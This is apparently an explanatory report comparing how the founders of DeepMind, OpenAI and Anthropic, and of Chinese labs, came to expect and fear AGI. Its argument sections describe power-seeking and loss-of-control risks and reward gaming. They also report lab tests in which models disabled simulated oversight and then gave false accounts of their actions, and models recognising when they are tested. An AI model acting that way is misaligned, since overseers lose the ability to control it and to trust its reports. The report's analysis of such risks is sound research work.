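# Safety-Motivated and Engineering-Motivated Founding of AGI Labs in China and the West

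## The question and what the labs' histories can show

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do almost all the mental work people can do. Companies in Britain, the United States and China are trying to build it. Before large language models existed, a network of writers, researchers and funders already treated AI catastrophe as a central problem. The founders of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had contact with this network, which this report calls the risk community. It includes the Singularity Institute, a small American nonprofit that opened in 2000, and effective altruism, a movement of people who try to work out how to do the most good with their money and careers. China's AGI labs had no such community around them. DeepSeek grew out of a hedge fund, Zhipu out of a university laboratory, and Tencent's AI work out of an internet company.

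The two groups of labs offer a rough test of whether everyone who takes AGI seriously ends up afraid of it. Fear here means catastrophic concern, the view that advanced AI could kill or permanently disempower very many people.

The claim that expecting AGI leads to catastrophic concern has a strong and a weak version. If E is expecting AGI and C is catastrophic concern, the strong version is that E is enough to produce C, so P(C | E) is close to 1. The weak version is that E only makes C more likely, meaning that P(C | E) is higher than P(C | not E) and that the expectation itself causes some of the difference. The causal condition matters because a person might have learned both to expect AGI and to fear it from the same friends, books and employers. A few clear exceptions would refute the strong version, but exceptions alone, however many, would not refute the weak one.

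### What the terms mean

People have used "AGI" loosely for most of its history. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori et al., 2026) traces the term to a 1997 paper by Mark Gubrud. Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind, coined it independently in 2001 for a book by the researcher Ben Goertzel. Definitions still differ. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin et al., 2026), a Google DeepMind report, sets the threshold at the performance of the median person on most cognitive tasks. Expert surveys have often asked about machines that can do most human professions at least as well as a typical human, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026). *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of 111 AI experts, used a much higher threshold, requiring systems to be better at scientific and technical research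 than the best human scientists. Two people who both "expect AGI" may therefore expect quite different machines, and those who expect systems that outperform the best scientists have more obvious reason for concern.

Superintelligence is AI far more capable than the best humans in nearly every field. Genewein and colleagues define it more strictly, as AI that would reliably beat tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem using 2010 technology.

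One route from AGI to superintelligence is recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research that produces better AI, which then does the same. The mathematician I. J. Good described the idea in 1965 and called it an "intelligence explosion". In Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark reserve the term for an AI system that can design and develop its own successor with no human help. They wrote that Anthropic had not built such a system, although its model Claude already wrote more than 80% of the code that the company merged. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports that researchers disagree about whether such a loop would lead to an explosion. Those who worry about it tend to worry about speed. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) raises the possibility that capabilities will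 outpace safety research and society's ability to respond.

Loss of control means AI systems acting against human wishes in ways people cannot stop or reverse. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) names three conditions for it: the systems can undermine human control, they tend to do so, and people deploy them in settings that give the systems the opportunity. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also counts cases in which people passively hand over control. *AI Survival Stories*, by the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, uses the same phrase for something milder, a world where AI systems hold political power but leave people a good deal of freedom in their own lives. A lab's chief executive who mentions "loss of control" could mean any of these, so it is worth checking which.

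### From expecting AGI to fearing it

The argument that leads from expectation to fear has four steps:

1. AGI is coming.
2. It may not share our aims.
3. We may be unable to correct it.
4. The result could be catastrophic.

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) presents a well-known longer version of this argument. Carlsmith wrote it while at Open Philanthropy, a funder in the risk community. He set out six premises about the years up to 2070 and estimated the probability of each, assuming the earlier ones hold. He put the overall probability of an existential catastrophe by this route at about 5%, and by May 2022 he had raised it to more than 10%.

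People can agree about AGI and still disagree about nearly everything else in a chain like this. Suppose, for illustration, that two people both think AGI is 95% likely. If one gives each of the three remaining steps an 80% chance and the other gives each 30%, the first arrives at a 49% chance of catastrophe and the second at less than 3%. A survey limited to when AGI will arrive could not reveal this difference.

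The case for the step about aims rests largely on how developers train AI. They reward something measurable that stands in for what they want, and an agent can score well on the measure without doing what they want. In one experiment, researchers rewarded an agent for reducing the number of visibly unwatered tomatoes, and it learned to put a bucket over its head. Thorstad (2026) retells this example in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* and accepts that some misalignment of this sort will happen, but he denies that anyone has shown it will be bad enough to support the argument. Power would help an agent reach many different goals, but it does not follow that the agent will seek power by any means. He points out that money would serve many of his own goals, yet he would not rob a bank.

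Thorstad also argues that language models understand instructions far better than the simple agents in the famous examples. He told GPT-4o, by then an old OpenAI model, to imagine that its only goal was to cure cancer as fast as possible, and asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. But a model's answers in conversation are weak evidence of how it will act. Bengio and colleagues describe laboratory tests in which models told to reach a goal "at all costs" disabled simulated oversight and then gave false accounts of what they had done. Those tests are not conclusive either, because the instruction almost invited the behaviour.

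Someone who accepts that AGI might have bad aims can still expect humans to reliably detect dangerous systems and switch them off, which Cappelen and colleagues call "oversight". They doubt that oversight would hold for long, because more powerful systems need more reliable safeguards. Bengio and colleagues add that models now regularly recognise when they are being tested, which makes dangerous systems harder to detect. Open-weight models are even harder to correct, because anyone can download and change their trained parameters and the developer cannot recall the copies.

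The last step can also fail. Carlsmith distinguishes AI systems that cause more than a trillion dollars of damage from those that disempower practically everyone, and a person could well expect the first without the second. A few philosophers even question whether the end of human rule would be a catastrophe, for instance because our successors might be wiser than we are.

A person can also expect AGI without expecting superintelligence, which weakens all four steps without refuting them. In *Trump on superintelligence*, the blogger jacquesthibs (2026) had the impression that Chinese AI companies held roughly this position in November 2026. That is one observer's reading, but the position is a natural one, since a machine about as clever as a person sounds manageable. Cappelen and colleagues reply that millions of human-level AIs in charge of much of the economy and of weapons systems might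 threaten humanity even if none of them were a genius.

Cappelen and colleagues think optimists should explain which safeguard will save us, and that it would be unreasonable to be very sure of any of them. They may be right about what people should believe, but the labs' histories are evidence of what people do believe. A founder who expects AGI without fearing it may be making a serious mistake, but is still a counterexample to the claim that expecting AGI is enough to make someone fear it.

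### Expectations, statements and costly actions

It helps to record separately what each lab's leaders expected, what they said about danger, and what sacrifices they made for safety. A sacrifice here is a safety step that requires the lab to give up money, time, freedom or reputation, such as holding back a finished model or giving outsiders the power to block a release.

It is hard to establish even whether a lab expects to build AGI soon. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute for International Economics told Thompson (2026), in *How China Thinks About AI*, that DeepSeek and Moonshot, another Chinese lab, both describe AGI as their goal. But an ambitious goal attracts staff and investors, and a company can adopt one sincerely without expecting to reach it soon.

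Labs may warn about danger for reasons other than fear. When Anthropic warned about recursive self-improvement in June 2026, Fortune (2026) noted that the company was urging an industrywide pause just as it prepared to sell shares to the public. Sceptics could read such warnings as a business strategy, according to Scientific American. *GT Economic Investigates* (2026), in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, attributed American executives' later calls for a slowdown to a wish to keep their hold on the market. The newspaper has an obvious interest in saying so, but it is fair to raise the same suspicion about any company. Actions that require a lab to give something up are better evidence of its motives because they are harder to fake. They still need interpreting, since a lab that keeps its model's parameters private may be protecting the public, its revenue, or both.

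The more likely a worried lab leader would be to speak up, the more strongly silence suggests that a leader is not worried. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a certain leader is worried. If worried leaders in that position stay silent 80% of the time, and unworried ones always do, then silence lowers that chance to about 44%. If worried leaders stayed silent only 20% of the time, the chance would fall to about 17%.

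China looks closer to the first case. Thorbecke (2026) reported in *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* that Beijing has dismissed some AI warnings as "fearmongering" and sees the calls to slow down as an attempt to hold China back. The New York Times' *Where Are China's A.I. Doomers?* raised the possibility that officials are silencing pessimists, and described the censorship of posts about crashes involving autonomous driving. Those posts concerned road accidents, so their censorship is better evidence of the general climate than of any rule about AGI. The climate may also be changing. In November 2026 the Communist Party's theory journal warned that AI could threaten human survival. Some labs may be quiet for a reason other than calm or fear of speaking. Chorzempa thinks Chinese labs see American ones as handling the hard problems of alignment, the work of making AI pursue the aims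 people intend, and believe they can use the results.

Western leaders may also hold back in public. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, wrote in a series of posts that many executives choose sensible-sounding words for the press and express fear in private. *What the Past Tumultuous Week in AI Safety is All About* (Mok, 2026) quotes the posts. Coxon is only one person, and he left in protest, but his account is a reason not to treat Western public statements as a full record either.

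### What a comparison of labs can settle

If a lung cancer study enrolled only smokers and many of them stayed healthy, it would show that smoking is not enough to cause cancer. But without non-smokers for comparison, it could not show that smoking is harmless.

A comparison of labs that all expect AGI has the same gap. If some of their leaders plainly do not fear catastrophe, the comparison shows that expecting AGI is not enough to produce the fear. But it cannot show whether expecting AGI makes people more likely to worry, because that also depends on how many people who doubt AGI are worried. Suppose that half of the leaders who expect AGI are worried. If half of the doubters are worried too, the expectation makes no difference, but if only one doubter in twenty is worried, people who expect AGI are ten times as likely to be worried.

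Testing the milder claim requires comparing people who believe AGI is coming with people who doubt it. Some Western labs, including Meta and Mistral, had leaders who doubted it, and surveys of individual researchers include both groups. Neither source isolates the effect of that belief. Labs that doubted AGI also differed from DeepMind or Anthropic in their founders and funders. In a survey taken at one time, some respondents may have had the fear before they began to take AGI seriously, which would produce the same correlation even though the belief did not cause the fear. The Chinese labs differ from the Western ones in politics, law and money as well as in their distance from the risk community, so any of these differences could explain a contrast in what their leaders say.

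"Safety-motivated" and "engineering-motivated" are also the ends of a scale, and founders rarely sit at either end. Jordan Schneider, who edits the newsletter ChinaTalk, told Thompson that the people building AI in the West were deeply shaped by the science fiction they read when young, such as Iain M. Banks's novels about a society after AGI. Schneider called this a "hot take", but a founder can easily share the hope in such novels while also feeling fear, scientific curiosity and a wish to make money. An engineer at a lab that grew out of a hedge fund can likewise worry about where the work is going. Motives like these are hard to document. A lab's founding background, meaning where its founders, first staff and first money came from, is easier to trace through records, so it is a firmer basis for sorting the labs.

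## DeepMind, founded in London in 2010

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010 to build AGI. Google bought the company in 2014 and merged it with another of its research groups in 2023 to form Google DeepMind. The founders had different reasons for starting it. Legg considered AI the greatest threat to humanity this century, while Hassabis mainly wanted a tool for science. Suleyman, a childhood friend of Hassabis and a progressive activist, cared more about practical problems, such as nurses' pagers.

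### Legg and the Singularity Institute

Legg, a New Zealander trained in mathematics, was working as a software engineer when he read *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, a hopeful book by the futurist Ray Kurzweil. He came away thinking there was a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2028. TIME reported in 2023 that he took this forecast seriously enough to return to university in 2003 for a doctorate in Switzerland.

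In *Machine super intelligence*, Legg (2008) studied idealised agents that can learn to do well in almost any environment. The best known is AIXI, devised by his supervisor, Marcus Hutter. AIXI starts with no knowledge of its surroundings. It considers every computable environment that fits what it has observed, gives more weight to the simpler ones, and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward. No real computer could run it, but it sets an upper limit on how well a general-purpose agent can perform. The reward can be almost anything, so such an agent could be extremely intelligent and still have terrible aims. The thesis ends by discussing what superintelligence would mean for the world.

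After finishing the thesis, Legg won a prize of 10,000 Canadian dollars from the Singularity Institute, which Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught AI theorist, had co-founded. Much of the institute's early work concerned "friendly AI", meaning AI designed from the start to be safe for humans. By 2024 the institute, now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, had concluded that further AI development would lead to human extinction by default.

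In 2006 Yudkowsky, Kurzweil and the investor Peter Thiel, one of the institute's largest early donors, started its annual conference, the Singularity Summit. The "singularity" is the point at which machines overtake human intelligence and change the world beyond recognition. Kurzweil looked forward to it and Yudkowsky feared it, so people at the Summit were more likely to agree that superintelligence was coming than that they should fear it.

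### How DeepMind found its investors

By 2009 Legg was a postdoctoral researcher at University College London, where he met Hassabis, a former chess prodigy and video game designer who had moved into neuroscience. They met at a lecture on AI safety, according to TBPN Digest's *Sebastian Mallaby on The Infinity Machine* (2026), a summary of an interview with Hassabis's biographer. Upcoming's *Machine super intelligence* (2009) advertised a talk Legg gave around that time. Most of the talk was about what intelligence is and how to formalise it, but the last topic listed was whether building a superintelligent machine was a good idea. It is not certain that this was the lecture where they met.

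DeepMind's founders struggled to raise money in Britain. Hassabis told a Stanford audience in June 2026 that the business plan was to solve intelligence, then use it to solve everything else, and that "people were quite confused" (McDowell, 2026). According to Millicosm's *Book Review*, a blogger's account of the biography, Legg therefore took him to the Singularity Summit and introduced him to Yudkowsky, who introduced them both to Thiel. Hassabis then won Thiel over by talking about chess at a party at Thiel's home. Business Insider's *DeepMind's cofounder Demis Hassabis is a chess champion* (2023) reports that he explained that the best players understand the different strengths of the bishop and the knight, although the two pieces have the same value.

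Thiel's link to the Singularity Institute does not show that he invested for safety reasons. According to *Book review*, a LessWrong review of the biography, he liked DeepMind in 2010 partly because it was a contrarian bet, and by late 2012 he would not invest more because it had become too expensive and too mainstream. An investor mainly concerned with overseeing a dangerous technology would have had more reason to keep investing as it advanced.

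Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, is a clearer case of an investor worried about AI. Backreaction's *Will AI cause the extinction of humans?* (2011) reports that he told a conference in Copenhagen that August that he had no doubt people would soon create AI superior to humans, and that he feared it would wipe us out. His fund invested in DeepMind's second and third rounds, but not its first, and ended up with about 1% of the company, which would have given him little formal control. People sometimes name him with Thiel as one of DeepMind's original backers, an error Tallinn himself has corrected. He later invested in Anthropic.

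Not everyone in these circles accepted the institute's arguments. In May 2011, Tallinn discussed them with Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, which published the conversation (GiveWell, 2011). Karnofsky thought the institute's work depended on a "hard takeoff", a sudden jump to superintelligence, and he questioned whether one would happen. He expected teams of humans and computers to surpass human ability before computers did so alone, even in the study of intelligence itself.

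The risk community contributed to DeepMind's founding mainly through an introduction to a wealthy person who did not find AGI absurd. Hassabis says he would have worked on AI anyway, in academia if necessary, so the community probably did not create his ambition. But it helped him pursue that ambition in a company, even though the institute involved feared what such a company might build.

### What Legg said about timing and extinction

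In a 2011 interview for a series on AI risk, Legg gave a 10% chance of human-level AI by 2018, a 50% chance by 2028 and a 90% chance by 2050, assuming no global catastrophe halted progress. At the end of that year, he wrote that his forecast was a log-normal distribution, which has a long tail of later dates, with a mean of 2028 and 2025 as the most likely year.

Legg was much less precise about extinction. When the interviewer asked how likely human extinction was as a result of "badly done AI", he replied that if this meant extinction within about a year of something like human-level AI, he did not know: "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%." He didn't think anybody had a good estimate. The question assumed that AI had been done badly, so his answer is not necessarily his overall estimate. If he had thought there was a 50% chance of AI being done badly, for example, his range would have implied an overall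 risk of between 2.5% and 25%.

Still, he called AI his "number 1 risk for this century", with an engineered pathogen close behind. By any reasonable reading, he was worried that AI could be catastrophic, and he said so in public while building a company to create AGI.

In the interview, Legg also partly explained why he went ahead. He saw a "chicken and egg" problem, because nobody could make AGI safe without understanding how it would work, and purely abstract analysis would be "very shaky". One reader objected that researchers could study a range of possible designs, and check that they were safe to explore, without trying to build AGI. The objection seems fair, and Legg's view was convenient for someone with an AGI company. But he also worried that if companies or governments secretly panicked about the risk, they might start an arms race.

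By 2023 he was more optimistic. He told TIME there was a 70% chance that by 2028 he and others would solve the problem of making powerful AI behave as its creators intend. He still put the chance of AGI by 2028 at 50%. If the two were independent, which they probably aren't, the chance of AGI arriving by 2028 with the problem unsolved would be 15%.

### Was safety a founding motive?

Hassabis's main motive seems to have been science. He told the Stanford audience that AI was his way of trying to build "the ultimate tool for science", a mission he said he had followed for more than 30 years. His biographer, Sebastian Mallaby, interviewed him for more than 30 hours and spoke to about 100 people around him. Ahmed (2026), in *Silicon Valley has no monopoly on AI brainpower*, quotes Mallaby's conclusion that Hassabis's "primary motivation is scientific discovery".

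These accounts date from 2026, after Hassabis had shared a Nobel Prize for AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, and people tend to remember their motives as neater than they were. The two-step plan of 2010 supports the same reading, since it promised knowledge and did not mention danger. However, the plan was a pitch to investors, and few founders would open a pitch with the risk of extinction.

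Safety influenced how Hassabis wanted to build AGI. *Book review* quotes Mallaby as writing that Hassabis was "never part of the Singularity crowd" but shared its assumption that a single project offered the best chance of safe AI. He imagined elite scientists working together in a secluded research centre, much like those of the Manhattan Project. Most likely, Legg brought the fear of catastrophe to DeepMind and Hassabis accepted it as a reason to build AGI carefully.

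Some of the pressure on Google for oversight came from Suleyman, a founder who wasn't especially worried about AGI. He was the keenest of DeepMind's leaders to press for an ethics and safety board, but in Millicosm's judgement he never believed in superintelligence. His concerns included the effect of job losses on tax revenue.

Legg also spread his views through hiring. He told job applicants how soon AGI might arrive and what risks it could pose, partly to see whether they could think beyond the state of the art. DeepMind's chief operating officer, Lila Ibrahim, said her conversations with him led her to worry about her children's future. Because applicants like her heard from Legg both why to expect AGI and why to fear it, DeepMind's staff could hold both views without one having led to the other.

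### The ethics board and other costly actions

DeepMind soon needed far more money than its early investors would provide, and Hassabis hated fundraising. Facebook offered more than Google, but Hassabis turned it down because Mark Zuckerberg did not seem to see that AI was more important than virtual reality or 3D printing. Hassabis also rejected a bid from Elon Musk, a small shareholder who later became a rival, mainly because Google could credibly promise enough computing power.

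The sale to Google in 2014 came with two safety conditions. Google would not use DeepMind's technology for weapons, and an independent committee would oversee the deployment of AGI. DeepMind was making a serious demand, since Google would have to give up some control over what might become its most valuable product. It is less clear what DeepMind itself sacrificed, because Google accepted the terms and the reported reason for refusing Facebook's larger offer was unrelated to safety. Hassabis also had an ordinary managerial reason to want autonomy, because he doubted that such a large company could make good decisions quickly.

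The oversight committee soon failed. Hassabis invited Musk to join it, and it held a meeting at SpaceX, Musk's rocket company. Musk then helped found OpenAI in 2015. DeepMind's leaders spent several more years trying to win a separate legal structure with independent oversight, but Google ended those talks in 2021, the Wall Street Journal reported at the time. Millicosm wrote that by August 2026 DeepMind had no oversight committee and was selling military technology to the government. Mallaby also acknowledges that Hassabis has backed away from the weapons commitment, according to TBPN Digest.

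These failures show that a safety condition has little force when the parent company controls the money and the computers, but they don't show that the founders were insincere. Hassabis stayed at Google, though leaving over the broken arrangements would have been stronger evidence of commitment.

Google's caution with chatbots had a clearer downside, since the company lost the chance to be first when OpenAI released ChatGPT. But Hassabis told Mallaby that Google had underestimated how willing the public would be to use tools that make things up. The caution seems to have come more from concern for the company's reputation than from fear of catastrophe.

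The safety team has lasted longer than the governance plans. Legg has led DeepMind's technical work on AGI safety since the early years, which aims to prevent a catastrophe caused by AI that develops harmful goals of its own. Such a team costs money and occupies researchers who could be improving products. But having one does not mean that DeepMind trains its models more safely than other labs. Legg said in 2023 that there was nothing special about the methods behind Gemini, Google's main model family, and that more interesting ones might be needed a generation or two later.

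### DeepMind's position in 2025 and 2026

In April 2025 DeepMind published a long paper on AGI safety that treated AGI by 2030 as plausible. It focused on the dangers of people misusing AI and of AI pursuing aims its developers did not intend.

Hassabis gave a similar date in June 2026, predicting AGI in "2030 plus or minus a year", according to Business Chief's *AGI Could Be Ready by 2030, Says Google DeepMind CEO*. In a July essay, *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, he defines AGI as a system with all the cognitive capabilities of the brain. Genewein and colleagues, who wrote for the same lab, use a much lower threshold, that of the median person.

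In the essay, Hassabis calls his attitude to AGI "cautious optimism". He expects it to help produce new drugs and clean energy, and perhaps an era in which resources no longer limit human progress. He also warns that developers will need strong safeguards to keep control of systems that improve themselves. He is confident that people can solve the technical problems given enough time, but he thinks the race between companies and countries leaves too little.

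His main proposal is a US standards body, funded mostly by industry, to test the most capable models. At first, labs would voluntarily share models for up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before its developer could deploy it in the US market. The body could also coordinate a slowdown among the leading labs if the danger became serious enough.

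A rule like this could delay Google's products, but proposing it does the company little harm until someone adopts it. By then, labs also had a commercial reason to want clear rules. Axios reported in *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) that an export-control order had frozen Anthropic's most powerful models overnight, and that the company spent two and a half weeks negotiating their release with no established procedure.

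Hassabis has openly acknowledged how far the original plan has slipped, telling Mallaby that he was succeeding as an inventor of AI and failing as a steward of it. In August 2026 he stepped down as chief executive to become chairman of Google DeepMind and chief scientist of Alphabet, Google's parent company. He told staff that AGI was close and that getting the next steps right was critical for humanity (Nolan, 2026, *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*). Koray Kavukcuoglu took over daily operations but not the title, and reports directly to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai.

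## OpenAI, and the departure that produced Anthropic

Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Greg Brockman, Ilya Sutskever and several colleagues founded OpenAI, which later released ChatGPT, as a nonprofit laboratory in December 2015, almost two years after Google bought DeepMind. Around the end of 2020, some of OpenAI's most senior researchers left to start Anthropic. The founders of both labs feared advanced AI, but OpenAI's founders also feared Google. They spoke about that second fear more frankly in private than in public.

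### Altman, Musk and *Superintelligence*

In February 2015 Altman, then running the start-up funder Y Combinator, wrote in a blog post, *Machine intelligence, part 1*, that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". He thought an engineered virus was more certain to happen but less likely to kill everyone.

*Sam Altman's 2015 Blog Posts Machine Intelligence Parts 1 & 2* reproduces the sequel, in which he wrote that such machines were probably still decades away. So his fear did not depend on thinking they were close. He wanted governments to regulate the work. Beyond a certain point, for example, researchers might have to use computers cut off from the internet, and a human might have to approve each step of any self-improving program.

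Altman already knew people in the risk community. He thanked several of them for reading drafts, especially Dario Amodei, an AI researcher who later co-founded Anthropic. The others included Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (formerly the Singularity Institute), and Holden Karnofsky of GiveWell.

He also recommended *Superintelligence* (2014), by the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom. Bostrom argued that a highly intelligent machine could have almost any goal, and that the first project to build one might gain a decisive advantage over the rest of the world. Musk had praised the book on Twitter in 2014 and called AI potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons. According to a comment on *OpenAI email archives from Musk v. Altman*, Musk and Altman each met Bostrom at least once in 2015.

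Musk also gave $10 million for research on AI risk to the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with threats to humanity's survival. GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015) put the annual budgets of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and Bostrom's institute at about $1 million each, which made his gift about five times their combined annual budgets.

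Readers could take Bostrom's book as a warning that nobody might control a superintelligence, or as a warning that one company might. The first is a reason to want fewer labs and more time, but the second is a reason to start another lab.

### Fear of Google and DeepMind

On 25 May 2015 Altman wrote to Musk that he thought it was "almost definitely not" possible to stop humanity from developing AI. If it was going to happen anyway, he wrote, it would be good for "someone other than Google" to do it first, and he proposed a "Manhattan Project for AI". The message appears in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, which collects correspondence made public through Musk's later lawsuit and on OpenAI's blog. Because the two sides were in a legal fight, the selection may not be fair to either. But the founders were writing to each other rather than to the press, so the messages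 are better evidence than most of what labs publish.

In June, Altman suggested that the new lab build the first general AI, use it for "individual empowerment" and make safety "a first-class requirement". In November, before the founders had chosen a name for the lab, he proposed bylaws that would require the board's consent to release any technology that might compromise the safety of humanity.

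In their draft of the announcement's opening paragraphs, Musk and Altman wrote about benefiting humanity and keeping AI out of "the hands of the few", but did not mention danger. Musk told Altman that the whole point of the release was to attract top talent. The published announcement did acknowledge that AI could badly damage society if people built or used it incorrectly.

Privately, Musk worried about DeepMind in particular. In February 2016 he wrote that it was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that it would be very bad news if it won, because of its "one mind to rule the world philosophy". In September 2017 Brockman and Sutskever reminded him that OpenAI's goal was to avoid an "AGI dictatorship", and agreed with him that Hassabis might create one. The fear had some basis, since Hassabis preferred a single project.

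Brockman and Sutskever wrote that letter because they had begun to fear the same thing from Musk. The founders were planning a for-profit company, and Musk wanted to be its chief executive, own more than half of the shares and have initial control. Brockman and Sutskever warned him that this would give him a path to absolute control over AGI. They asked Altman why the title of chief executive mattered so much to him, and whether AGI was truly his main motivation. They also admitted that they had let the prospect of making money influence their own decisions.

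In the same letter, the two OpenAI founders criticised AI experts who dismissed safety "because they don't really believe that they'll build AGI". They made this claim in passing and gave no evidence for it. They expected AGI themselves. In July 2017 Sutskever had told Musk that in as little as four years there might be enough computing power for a real chance of "waking up to AGI", given the right algorithm, which he thought would take another two to four years to find.

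By January 2018 Musk believed that OpenAI was headed for "certain failure relative to Google". Brockman replied that OpenAI's "biggest tool" was the moral high ground. He wrote that to keep it, they should try to stay a nonprofit and put more effort into the control problem, because "It doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies." He also thought OpenAI was on course to solve safety, at least in outline, within three years. Brockman seems to have been sincerely worried, and he also saw that being worried helped with recruitment and reputation. Musk left the board the following month.

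Fear, rivalry and ambition are hard to separate in this correspondence because they all supported the same decision. If AGI is dangerous and nobody can stop its development, well-meaning people should build it first, and whoever builds it first will be very powerful. Still, the founders wrote far more about Google, computing power, pay and control of the company than about how to make a machine safe.

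### Openness, money and the Charter

OpenAI's name suggested that it would prevent a monopoly by sharing the technology with everyone. Slate Star Codex's *Should AI Be Open?* (2015) compared this to ending a monopoly on atomic weapons by sending every household instructions for building a cheap bomb. When someone sent Musk the essay, Sutskever replied that it would make sense to become less open as AI came closer. He wrote that "open" meant everyone should benefit, and that it was "totally OK to not share the science". He added that sharing everything was still the right strategy for a while because it helped with recruitment. That March, Brockman proposed telling a fact-checker at Wired something similar, without mentioning recruitment.

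Musk had insisted on announcing $1 billion in funding, saying $100 million would sound "hopeless" next to what Google or Facebook spent. The announced backers included Peter Thiel, an early investor in DeepMind. According to Fortune's *OpenAI emails show Elon Musk backed plans to become for-profit business* (2024), OpenAI as a nonprofit raised less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from others.

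About a fifth of that total came from the risk community. In March 2017 Open Philanthropy, the funder where Carlsmith later worked, granted OpenAI $30 million over three years, and Karnofsky, who ran it, joined OpenAI's board. Open Philanthropy said it mainly wanted a say in OpenAI's approach to safety and governance. It also disclosed that Karnofsky was engaged to Dario Amodei's sister, Daniela, and shared a house with Dario, who by then worked at OpenAI. Karnofsky had changed his mind a good deal since 2011, when he was sceptical of the Singularity Institute.

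The grant bought only temporary influence. In September 2017, Altman reported that the plan for a for-profit company had "irked" Karnofsky, and that Karnofsky might give much more if OpenAI remained a nonprofit. The founders dropped the plan that month. In 2019, OpenAI created a for-profit company after all, capping its first investors' returns at 100 times their money. Microsoft invested $1 billion that year.

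In April 2018, OpenAI published its Charter, which defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". OpenAI also made an unusual promise in it to stop competing with, and start helping, any "value-aligned, safety-conscious" project that came close to building AGI first. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the other project would succeed within two years.

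Keeping this promise could require OpenAI to give up its whole business. But OpenAI decides whether a rival is close enough to AGI and shares its values, so outsiders can't easily show that it has broken the promise. The founders were right to see a race as dangerous, and the clause was a serious idea for ending one. In practice, OpenAI kept competing with every other lab, including Anthropic, which its own safety-minded former staff founded.

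### Who left OpenAI, and why

Dario Amodei was OpenAI's vice president of research and had led the work on GPT-2 and GPT-3, the language models that preceded ChatGPT. OpenAI announced his departure in December 2020. Daniela Amodei, who oversaw safety and policy, also left, as did Jack Clark, Tom Brown, Chris Olah, Sam McCandlish and Benjamin Mann. They co-founded Anthropic with Jared Kaplan, a physicist who had worked with them on GPT-3.

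At the time, nobody described the split as a quarrel over safety. OpenAI said Amodei and a handful of colleagues were planning a project that would probably focus less on products and more on research. When Anthropic introduced itself in May 2021, Amodei said that large AI systems could be very useful but were also unpredictable, unreliable and opaque, and that the company would work on those problems.

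The later accounts are more direct. Amodei told Fortune in 2023 that his group had believed that models would keep improving with more computing power, and that scale alone would not make them safe. In a 2024 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, he denied that the Microsoft deal was the reason for leaving. He said that arguing with someone else's vision was unproductive, and that it was better to pursue your own with people you trust. These explanations are compatible, but the founders did not spell out the disagreement until they were running a competitor.

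Jaan Tallinn, who had also backed DeepMind, led Anthropic's first funding round, which raised $124 million in May 2021. The other named investors were Dustin Moskovitz, the Facebook co-founder whose fortune paid for most of Open Philanthropy's grants; the Center for Emerging Risk Research, a nonprofit close to effective altruism; James McClave; and Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google. The risk community, which had mainly supplied introductions at DeepMind, supplied Anthropic's founders' circle and much of its first money.

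Sam Bankman-Fried led the next round, which raised $580 million in April 2022. He owned the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and was then one of the best-known donors in effective altruism. FTX collapsed that November, and a jury later convicted him of fraud. From 2023 Anthropic's biggest backers included Amazon and Google, neither of which came from effective altruism. Like DeepMind and OpenAI before it, Anthropic needed more money for computing than the people most worried about AI could provide.

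Anthropic's leaders have kept some distance from the term "effective altruism." Daniela Amodei told WIRED in 2025 that she did not identify with it and thought it outdated. But the company has close personal ties to the movement. Amodei's husband, Karnofsky, joined Anthropic's staff that year, and Carlsmith also works there.

### Anthropic's argument for building what it fears

Amodei prefers the term "powerful AI" to AGI. He means something like a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", with millions of copies of a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields. At an Axios event in September 2025, he put the chance of things going "really, really badly" at 25%. Few chief executives have given such a high estimate of the chance that their industry will cause a disaster.

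In a 2023 statement of its views on safety, Anthropic explained why it was building such systems anyway. It argued that the most serious problems might appear only in systems close to human ability, so safety researchers need access to the most capable models. Anthropic also promised to sound the alarm if the problems proved unsolvable.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that the risk of disaster from AI depends on the choices developers make. He says a careful company can publish its safety methods for others to copy, attract the best staff and make rivals follow its example. He calls this the "Race to the Top". He asks recruits who chose Anthropic because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down why, and he says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice.

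Amodei concedes "a real tension" in the strategy. It works better for the company in the lead, but taking the lead also speeds up the field. He thinks a halt is infeasible, and undesirable because authoritarian states might then build the technology first. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. He does not say what evidence would convince him, and a company's leaders are not the best people to decide when it should close.

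### Promises, costs and failures

OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 but spent about six months on safety work before releasing it. During those months, however, it released ChatGPT, which used a weaker model, and set off a race with Google.

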